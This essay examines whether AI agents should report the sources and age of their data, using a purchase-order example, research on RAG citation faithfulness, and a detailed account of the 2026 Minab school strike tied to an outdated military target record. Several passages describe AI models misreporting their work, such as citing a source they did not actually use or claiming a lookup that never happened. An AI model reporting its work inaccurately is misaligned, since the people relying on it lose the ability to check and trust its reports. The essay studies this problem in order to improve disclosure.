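# Should AI agents report where their data came from and how old they are?

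## What it means to report a source and its age

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in several steps, using software tools such as web search, file reading and database queries. People use agents to compare suppliers, review documents and prepare decisions, and they usually see only the final text. That text may draw on a database row from this morning, a web page from last spring and a figure the model learned in training, with nothing to show which is which. Provenance is where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way. Freshness is how recently someone knew the information to be accurate. An agent could report both with its conclusion. Whether agents should do this depends partly on whether anyone can trust what they report.

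### How an agent gets its information

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model on its own only produces text. When a task requires an outside fact, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to look up a product number in a warehouse database. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another tool call or the final answer.

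The context is everything in the model's input at a given moment. According to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it typically includes standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. If a database returns only the number 150, the model needs another query to determine whether that count is from this morning or last year.

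Agents can also lose dates during long tasks. Context space is limited, so developers cut down what the agent keeps in it. Anthropic describes clearing old tool results, replacing a long history with a summary, and giving sub-tasks to other agents, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) and often return only 1,000 to 2,000. Agents also save notes to files and read them back later. A price can survive any of these steps without its source and date.

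Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is simpler: a system fetches passages, and a model then answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and described providing provenance and updating a model's knowledge as open research problems. The system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each question, it gave the model the handful of passages whose vectors matched best. The model also had what it had learned in training, stored in its numerical parameters, so an answer could draw on a passage, the parameters or both. On one standard test, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the answer, so it could not have copied those answers from a source.

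### A purchase order with and without its sources

Consider a company in the euro area that buys filter cartridges from an American supplier and wants 550 of them on the shelf. At 10:00 on Monday 30 November 2026, its purchasing agent consults a stock count from 04:00 that morning, a supplier price list dated 1 October, and a European Central Bank (ECB) exchange rate that it fetches on the spot. It recommends:

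> Order 400 filter cartridges from the usual supplier. Expected cost: €10,000.

The same recommendation with sources and dates would read:

> Order 400 filter cartridges from the usual supplier. Expected cost: €10,000. Stock: 150 (warehouse database, counted six hours ago). Unit price: $29.00 (supplier's price list, sixty days old). Exchange rate: $1.16 per euro (ECB, fetched just now).

Both versions use the same arithmetic, but the longer one gives the buyer specific things to check. If the supplier has raised its price by 10% since October, which a phone call would reveal, the order will cost €11,000. If the morning shift has already taken 90 cartridges, the company needs 490 and the agent has ordered too few.

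Even the longer version gives only the most recent source of each piece of data. A clerk may have typed the price into the purchasing database from a supplier's PDF. Data lineage is the recorded path of data through systems, from first source to final use, and an error can enter at any point along it.

### What "how old" can mean

The three ages in the longer recommendation have different starting points. The stock count's age starts when someone counted the stock, the price's starts on the date on the list, and the exchange rate's starts when the agent fetched it. Side by side, these ages make the exchange rate look like the newest input.

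The exchange rate is older than the stock count. According to the ECB's *Euro foreign exchange reference rates* page, central banks normally agree the rates at around 14:10 Central European Time, and they are usually published at around 16:00 on working days. At 10:00 on a Monday, the latest rate therefore dates from Friday afternoon, nearly 68 hours earlier. The ECB suspended its Russian rouble rate after 1 March 2022, so an agent that looks up the last published value can retrieve, within a second, a figure more than four years old. The ECB also strongly discourages using its reference rates for transactions, but a buyer can discover this only if the recommendation names the source.

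For any one input, "how old is it?" has up to six answers. The table gives invented but ordinary dates for the three inputs.

| Date | Stock count | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fact held | From 04:00 today until the next withdrawal | From 1 October until the supplier's next change | Friday, about 14:10 |
| When someone observed it | Today, 04:00 | 1 October | Friday, about 14:10 |
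| When someone recorded it | Today, 04:20 | 5 October | Friday, about 16:00 |
| When someone last reviewed the record | No review | 16 November | No review |
| When the agent fetched it | Today, 10:00 | Today, 10:00 | Today, 10:00 |
| When the agent answered | Today, 10:01 | Today, 10:01 | Today, 10:01 |

The buyer cares about the top row, but its end point is unknown for the stock and the price. Information is stale when it is no longer true of the world but a system still stores or repeats it as if it were. If the supplier changed the price, the company's stored price went stale that day, and nothing in its database would record the change. The best available substitute for the unknown end point is the observation date, the last time anyone looked at the world itself. The later dates can mislead because they can be recent even when the observation is old. Suppose that on 16 November a manager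 checked the price file for typing errors and marked it as reviewed, without contacting the supplier. "Reviewed two weeks ago" would then be true but would give no information about the supplier's current price.

Technical standards already separate several of these dates. *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology* (Cox, Lefrançois and colleagues, 2025), a draft web standard for describing sensor data, distinguishes phenomenon time, the time a result applies to, from result time, when the observation ended. The two can be far apart, since a forecast applies to a time after it is completed and a geologist's finding may apply to the remote past. Database designers also distinguish valid time, when a fact is true in the world, from transaction time, when it entered the database.

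Lewis and colleagues showed early on that a new search can return old information. They asked their system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With a Wikipedia copy from the matching year, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. When they asked for the 2018 leaders but supplied the 2016 copy, accuracy fell to 4%, even though the system ran a new search for every question.

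Web pages pose a similar problem. Browsers and servers store copies of pages in caches and reuse them to avoid asking the original server again. *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for this practice by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines a response's age as the time since the original server generated or validated it. The response is "fresh" while its age is below a certain lifetime and "stale" afterwards, and a cache that has lost contact with the original server is allowed to serve a stale copy in some circumstances. Both words describe the age of the copy, not whether its contents are still accurate. A page that a server generated one second ago from the October price list is fresh even if the supplier has raised every price since October.

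An agent may also receive no observation date. Many developers connect agents to data through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for tools and files. Its July 2026 revision, summarised in the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), requires certain results to carry a "freshness hint", a number of milliseconds that guides how long software may reuse a copy. The requirement covers results from reading stored resources but not results from tool calls. The protocol also has an optional field for the time of last modification, which for the price would be 5 October, when the clerk typed it in. Neither field gives the observation date, though a tool's developer can add it.

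### Right answer, wrong source

A citation can point to a document that supports a statement and still misrepresent where the statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Many correct citations may not be faithful.

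Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves a document containing the answer, and the model writes "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model instead produced "Berlin" from its training and then attached a matching passage, the output is identical and the citation is still correct, but it is unfaithful. They call this second process post-rationalization. It becomes visible only when the match is poor, as when the model cites a document on Berlin's nightlife merely because it mentions the city. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a citation marker as "a promise about provenance", which post-rationalization breaks even when the answer is right.

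How the agent arrived at $29.00 hardly matters to a buyer who opens the price list and finds that figure, since the list supports it. Faithfulness matters more where readers cannot easily check, and Wallat and colleagues point to legal and medical questions with complex source documents. It also matters for the next order. If the supplier issues a new list, an agent that reads its price from the list will pick up the new price, while one that repeats a remembered price and cites the list will keep giving the old one.

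Nobody can establish faithfulness by reading a single answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that researchers must examine the model's internal computation, because a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory. *ProvenAI* (2026) tests the model from outside by removing one source from the context, running the question again, and checking whether the answer or its citations change. A change is good evidence that the source influenced the output. No change is harder to interpret, because a second document or the model's memory may have supplied the same fact.

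Whether a system used a passage can also be a matter of degree. One version of the system that Lewis and colleagues built weighted each passage for every token it generated. In a test about Ernest Hemingway, the passage that mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* had a high weight as the model began that title. The weights evened out after the first token, and they concluded that the model's parameters were enough to finish the title, so both the passage and the parameters had contributed to it.

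### What the agent reports and what the log shows

Suppose an agent gives an exchange rate one morning and says it was "fetched just now." That statement is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did and which sources it used. The model generates it in the same way as the rest of the answer, and it can be false. A trace is the log of what the agent did, including every tool call and its result. If a complete trace contains no request for an exchange rate that morning, the self-report is wrong.

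A trace can show that the price list entered the context, but not that the model took the price from it. It can therefore expose an invented lookup, but it cannot prove that a citation is faithful. A trace also lacks any details about the data that the tools didn't return. If the exchange-rate tool returned only a number, the trace will contain 1.16 and the time of the call, but it won't show that the rate dates from Friday. However, a trace can keep a tool's full result after the developers' software has cleared it from the context, so it may still contain a date that the model can no longer report.

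### Three questions in one

Whether agents should report sources and ages is partly a question of obligation. The buyer is responsible for a €10,000 order and has no other way to see what it is based on, which is a reason to think that the people who build and run the agent owe the buyer this information. But the information also takes time to read. Three dates fit into a recommendation, while a research task may draw on hundreds of documents, and a duty to list every date of every input would make the few that matter hard to find. Professions that have long passed on other people's information, such as intelligence analysis, have had to decide how much to disclose and when.

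A duty to report sources and their age would do little good if agents could not meet it accurately. They would have to name a source that supports the claim, give the right kind of date for it, and describe truthfully what they read. Experiments can measure each of these. They can also test calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. For example, an agent might say how confident it is that an October price still holds. Errors can do harm because a buyer who reads "price confirmed today" has less reason to call the supplier than a buyer who reads no date.

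Accurate disclosure might still not help the buyer, who may skip the dates, read them and sign anyway, or trust the recommendation more just because it cites sources. The only way to find out is to compare the orders of buyers who see the sources and dates with those of buyers who see only the recommendation, and check whether any improvement is worth the extra reading time.

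## The Minab school strike and its outdated target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The apparent target was a neighboring naval base that belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A US military database still listed the school building as part of the base, although a fence had separated the two for about a decade. A planning system that contained a language model helped prepare the strikes, and human commanders approved them.

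Anonymous officials have since told reporters that the databases carried warnings about outdated information and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. If that is true, knowing how old the information was may not have been enough to make the commanders stop.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the findings before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most of what is publicly known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, and some of it is available only through one outlet's summary of another's reporting. The evidence about the building is stronger because several news organisations examined satellite images of it.

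### How many people died

Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a toll of at least 175, citing Iranian officials, and Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed.

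Later counts are lower and more detailed. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Crust News gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The Associated Press also describes the state media figure of 168 as the total killed. That fits the Airwars range, so 168 was probably the total death toll, misreported as the number of children killed.

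### How the entry went out of date

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process said the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

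The official system is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies.

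Satellite images show how the building changed while its target record stayed the same. In 2013 it stood inside the base. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and The New York Times found that the nearby watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the site had gained a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post dated the dividing wall to 2015 and found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Exactly when the school opened is unclear.

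People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the "target coding" still labelled the building as military when the DIA passed its data to Central Command. But one of The Washington Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area.

In 2019 an analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

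The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the building already looked like a school, so the imagery's age alone cannot explain the error. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Analysts more likely misread these pictures or never used them to reconsider an older label, though this is an inference. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), an account of a CNN report, supports the idea of an older label because it puts the information on several targets, including the base, at more than ten years old.

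The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Hegseth's cuts to the office then stopped its work to update the list.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The CNN report, published on 7 July and citing three sources, described automated warnings in the database that staff used to develop targets. According to Harici's account, the warnings, which appeared in both MIDB and MARS, indicated that intelligence on certain targets was years out of date and needed revalidation. A target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders approved the targets despite the warnings.

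According to Cohen, two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment. Three anonymous sources are a narrow basis for a claim this important, and only the Pentagon's unpublished report could show which warning appeared beside the Minab entry.

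The sources also said the entry stayed out of date because analysts had thousands of targets to update and started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed facilities were a lower priority, so nobody updated the entry for the base beside the school. Even before the war, the DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, according to The New York Times.

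The military also expects intelligence officers to verify old DIA data against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. An optional process called target vetting tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for this target. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and Erfan reports that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

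### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System is military planning software made by Palantir. It combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data on a dashboard for commanders. The Washington Post reported that during planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Officers can also use it to choose munitions and calculate fuel.

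Anthropic's Claude was one component, and accounts of its role differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) writes that Claude quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder goes further, reporting that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

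In all these accounts, people made the final decision. Legal advisers reviewed nominated targets, and approval usually came from a three-star commander or someone more senior. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot.

None of these accounts describes what Maven or Claude displayed about the Minab building. Claude may never have processed the building's entry. If it summarised the entry, it might have kept the staleness warning or dropped it, just as summaries of an agent's context can drop dates. The strike is therefore strong evidence that an outdated record is dangerous, but we can learn little from it about how a language model handles one.

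### Who or what was to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in satellite imagery and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They described the base as a "deliberate target", a fixed site that planners select in advance, and said it had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

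That information was easy to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented the school's public profile, and the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

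Bloomberg's September investigation complicated that account. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan. That article's headline puts the blame on AI, which goes beyond the findings the article reports. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

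Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People created the false label long before Claude existed and left it in place for years. The September findings concern why nobody caught it in February 2026, and misplaced trust in software may be part of the reason. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the review, so they were closer to the evidence than Semafor's, but the claim about staff expectations comes from a single investigation.

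In 1999, with no AI involved, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. If Bloomberg's account is right, some staff in 2026 made the same kind of assumption about software.

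### Findings and changes since the strike

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

The Pentagon's own inquiry has moved slowly. An independent investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, but as of early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, Cohen reports. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

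Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg, the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

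Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags an error but nobody edits the official entry, the next person to consult that entry could find the same false label. The 2019 note failed in much the same way.

### What a commander would have needed to see

The table lists the relevant dates and what a commander could reasonably have concluded from each. The first two columns are based on the press accounts above, and the third is inference.

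| Date | Reported value | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Observation behind the military label | Probably more than ten years ago | The building's use needs checking |
| Imagery used for the target | About 2019 | It cannot show the building's use since then |
| Reviews of the building | Several, dates not public | Someone examined the file, perhaps without new evidence |
| Analyst's note | 2019, in a separate tool | The building has become a school |
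| Latest image described by CNN | December 2025 | Dozens of children are playing in the yard |

The most useful date for a commander would have been when someone last looked at the building and labeled it military. The date of the newest picture on file would not have been enough, because "imagery from 2019" could have suggested that someone had confirmed the label that year, even though the label may have been older and the pictures may have contradicted it. The commander would also have needed to know where the label came from and whether anyone had compared the site with current images or public records.

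A review date could have been worse than no date. Suppose the commander had seen this invented entry:

> Building: part of naval base. Last reviewed: 2025.

A busy reader would probably take this to mean that the building was still part of the base in 2025. But a reviewer can update that date without learning anything new about the site, like the manager who checked the price file only for typing errors. The reported reviews left a false label in place, so each one could have given the entry a newer date and made it no more accurate. There is no public evidence that commanders saw such dates or relied on them. A more useful version of the entry would read:

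> This building is labeled as part of a naval base, based on imagery from before 2016. The newest image on file is from 2019. The label has not been compared with current imagery or public records.

Maven could have listed every record it consulted, with accurate dates, and still omitted the analyst's note if it had no access to the tool that held it. A system can disclose the source and age only of records it has read. At best, it can also list the databases it did not search, if its designers know that those databases exist and might matter. Finding the note would have required a link between Maven and that tool, or a person who knew where to look.

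Even without the note, the commander had a duty to verify the target. Human Rights Watch (2026), responding to the preliminary findings, points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An old observation date would have been a reason to order a new image or search for the site online, and either could have revealed the school.

Time was short, but analysts might still have been able to compare old and new images of each site. At an assumed ten minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. The real task was larger, since analysts had thousands of entries to update and some changes take longer to interpret. But Central Command had more than a day, because staff were adding hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to The Washington Post.

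The bypassed warnings are the strongest reason to doubt that better disclosure would have saved the school. If CNN's sources are right, commanders already knew that some of the intelligence was old, and they chose speed. But the warnings may have been too general. If many entries carried the same notice, it gave commanders no reason to worry about the Minab building in particular. A notice such as "not compared with current imagery since 2019" would have pointed them to a specific check. No one has tested whether more specific wording would have changed their decision, and under the same pressure they might have ignored it too.

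The database could instead have blocked approval until someone recorded a new observation of the site. That would have made the check harder to skip, but an officer in a hurry could still have entered that day's date without looking at a new image.

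## What intelligence analysts must disclose, and what AI developers ask of models

Like a purchasing agent working for a buyer, an intelligence analyst reads material that an official has no time or means to gather, and gives the official a conclusion. US rules also require analysts to describe that material to the reader. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces these rules to the faulty 2002 intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress responded with a 2004 reform law that required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for keeping finished analysis timely, objective and independent of politics.

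Two ODNI directives from 2015 contain the main requirements. Directive 203 sets general standards for analysis, and Directive 206 covers how to cite sources.

### How analysts describe their sources

Under ODNI's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should identify the sources behind their judgments and describe what affects the quality of those sources. The factors it lists include accuracy, possible deception, bias, and "age and continued currency of information". Age alone does not determine whether information is current, since a survey of a mountain's height may still be current after ten years, while a stock count may be out of date after six hours.

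Analysts should also say what makes them uncertain, such as how current their information is, and how that uncertainty affects their conclusion. The directive assigns probability ranges to some common words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". It separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence, and analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A purchasing agent that followed these rules could write that the October price is likely to hold, then say in a new sentence that its confidence is low because it has seen only one price list.

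Another standard requires analysts to separate information from assumptions. The price list shows that the supplier charged $29.00 on 1 October. The €10,000 estimate assumes that the supplier still charges $29.00 on 30 November. Directive 203 calls for analysts to state such an assumption explicitly and to explain the consequences if it is wrong. The line "Expected cost: €10,000" doesn't show the buyer that the estimate depends on an assumption.

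### Which dates analysts must give

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, provides three main ways to present sources.

| Form | When analysts use it | What it requires about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation (a numbered endnote) | Whenever the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on one | Date of issue, publication or posting; if the online posting date is unknown, date of access |
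| Source descriptor (a short note on quality) | With a citation, preferably in the main text | Used when the time of the information differs significantly from the publication date |
| Source summary statement (an assessment of all the sources together) | Strongly encouraged, especially for complex products | No specific date, but it should cover strengths and weaknesses |

The rule for descriptors comes close to requiring an observation date. If a report from last week relies on a photograph from 2016, the report's publication date would make the photograph look new, so the analyst has to address the difference. Directive 206 covers only the types of product that agencies designate. It may not have applied to the Minab target record, where the gap was about a decade.

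The rule for undated web pages is weaker, because the endnote gives the date of access instead. An undated page of supplier prices read today would be listed with today's date, however old the prices were. An agent that copied this practice should at least label the date as the date of access.

Citations should also point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. For the cartridges, this is the supplier's price list rather than the database row a clerk typed from it. If a source can change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

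In a crisis or an urgent military operation, analysts may issue a product before its sourcing is complete, but must reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. The full sourcing helps whoever later investigates a mistake, but it may come too late for a commander who has to decide the day the product is first issued.

### AI output as a source

A newer ODNI standard, ICS 206-01, took effect in December 2024 and covers publicly and commercially available information. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced a non-public 2017 document and also sets out how to cite AI-generated material. Pangea Research, which explains intelligence methods to practitioners, says analysts must give enough detail about an AI tool for readers to judge its contribution. The same model can produce different results with a different prompt or settings.

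*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the data company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and quotes the prompt, which requests a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns how the analyst obtained the text, but not which articles the model used, if any, or how old they were. Requiring citations in the prompt also doesn't protect against post-rationalization.

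The standard's rule for data providers that are not the original source fits agents better. According to Pangea Research, a citation of such a provider should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. An agent that reads a database and passes on a price is this kind of provider. But the standard treats AI as a source that a human analyst cites. When an agent writes the recommendation itself, no analyst adds the descriptor, so the agent or the software around it has to.

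ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page lists both directives and the newer standard, with a notice that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

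In the purchase order, an agent that is truthful about what it does can't write "fetched just now" if it fetched nothing. Being truthful about uncertainty also gives it a reason to mention that the price may have changed. But this definition doesn't mention sources or the age of data, so on a narrow reading an agent could meet it by writing "Unit price: $29.00 (purchasing database)", which is true but leaves out the date of the price. An analyst citing the price list under Directive 206 would have to give its date, while a model following the general principle would include 1 October only if it recognized that two months made the price uncertain.

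Other parts of the Spec could lead a model to the same disclosure. The value of care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on, so a model drafting an intelligence assessment arguably should follow that profession's sourcing norms. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also directs the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information". If a buyer would call the supplier after seeing "1 October", that date is relevant information.

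By contrast, the Spec's new pages on conversation history and other context favor using such information silently or naturally where possible, according to Mowshowitz. That is sensible for a user's preferred writing style. But suppose the purchasing agent learned from a conversation last spring that the company wants 550 cartridges on the shelf. If the agent uses that target without saying so, nothing prompts the buyer to mention that the company has since halved production.

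Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the contrast. A rule can require a date for every price, while guidance based on character relies on the model to recognize when a conscientious adviser would mention a date. Such guidance may work better in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it is harder to audit. Anyone can check whether an endnote contains a date, but reviewers may disagree about whether an answer was forthcoming enough.

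### The case for a duty

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service. A buyer who uses a purchasing agent delegates much the same things but remains responsible for the order.

If the agent reports the source and its date, the buyer can give an October price less weight than a quotation from this morning. The buyer can also check the figure against the price list it came from, contest it if the supplier has withdrawn that list, and see which newer data to request before signing. The agent often already has the date and can pass it on in a few words, whereas the buyer would have to repeat the agent's search to find it.

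Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, make a similar case for language models in general, comparing them with students, journalists and scholars, whom we often ask to name their sources. They would require a citation when a statement is supposed to be an objective truth and its source is not obvious. Summaries would need no citations, because the source is the text being summarized. But an agent's summaries often do need them, because the agent may choose the documents itself and summarize pages the reader has never seen.

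Shaier and colleagues also want systems to assess when a source appeared and whether its claim is still relevant. Their example is the statement that Barack Obama is the US president, which was once true and still appears in many documents. A citation to one of those documents would accurately reflect what it says but would be useless to someone who wants to know who is president now.

### Objections to the duty

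One objection to reporting sources is that many citations make text harder to read, as Shaier and colleagues warn. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires sourcing that lets readers find the sources "while avoiding exhaustive source listings", and Directive 206 forbids optional background references whose only purpose is to show how much the analyst read. Analysts cite a source when part of the analysis depends on it. An agent following the same rule could still list the documents that agree with it and omit the rest, so it also has to list sources that contradict its conclusion.

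Some sources must stay confidential. A supplier may have offered a discount on condition that no other customer learns of it, and a medical agent may rely on another patient's record. Even a date can identify someone if only one person attended a meeting that day. Directive 206 also lets analysts leave details out of a citation as long as someone with the right access can still find the source, and the agency can reduce the sourcing in sanitized copies while keeping the full version. An agent could likewise write "a confidential supplier quotation from October" and save the details for an authorized reviewer. But the agency strips all sourcing from versions for public release, so public readers must trust that someone at the agency has checked the sources.

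Disclosure could also make people less careful. Shaier and colleagues point out that users tend to trust text more when it has a citation, though they probably will not open every source. They add that this is especially dangerous when time is short. If so, an agent that cites an outdated price list could do more harm than one that cites nothing. However large the effect is, agents should avoid disclosures that reassure without good reason, such as a recent review date or fetch date. A note such as "price not confirmed since 1 October" is better because it shows the buyer which check is missing. An agent that does not know the observation date should say so and not substitute a newer date of another kind.

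The objection that I find hardest to dismiss is about responsibility.

A duty to disclose is defensible alongside a duty to check, but it is a poor replacement for one. A company that deploys an agent could print "prices may be out of date" on every order and then blame the buyer for any loss. The notice would be accurate, but it would leave the checking to the person with the least time for it. Under Directive 203, agencies should work with the people who collect their information to identify and address critical gaps, and analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. By the same standard, an agent that can look up the supplier's current price should do so before it recommends the order, and report only the doubts that remain.

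### Three forms of the duty

Under an **always disclose** rule, the agent reports every input with its source and date. This is easy to audit, and the agent can't misjudge which inputs matter. For the cartridges, it would report the stock count, price and exchange rate, plus the 550 target and the choice of supplier. If "date" meant all six kinds of date, the first three inputs alone would come with 18 entries, some of them "unknown" or "no review". Few buyers would read them. The format works better between programs. One agent can pass a price to another with the date in a separate field, and the last agent can decide what to show the buyer.

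**Disclose when the source or its age could change the decision.** For each input, the agent estimates how far the true value could have moved since the last observation, and whether a move of that size would alter the order. Suppose the buyer can approve up to €10,500 without a manager. A 5% price rise would bring the order to that limit, which is plausible after sixty days. For the exchange rate to have the same effect, the euro would have to fall from $1.16 to about $1.105, or nearly 5%, since Friday. That is unlikely, so the agent can leave out the rate's age. The stock count is only six hours old, but the morning shift could have taken enough cartridges to change the quantity. The recommendation becomes:

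> I recommend ordering 400 filter cartridges from the usual supplier. The expected cost is €10,000 if the supplier's 1 October price of $29.00 still holds. A rise of more than 5% would need a manager's approval. The stock count is from 04:00 and excludes anything taken this morning.

The weakness is that the agent has to judge how quickly facts change, and it may be wrong. Buildings rarely change use, so an agent might have treated the age of the Minab label as unimportant. The threshold must therefore depend on the possible harm as well as the probability of a change. An agent may not need to mention a 1% chance of overspending by €500, but it should mention a 1% chance that a target is a school. It should also report when an important input has no observation date, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the agent never had the date or thought it was safe to omit.

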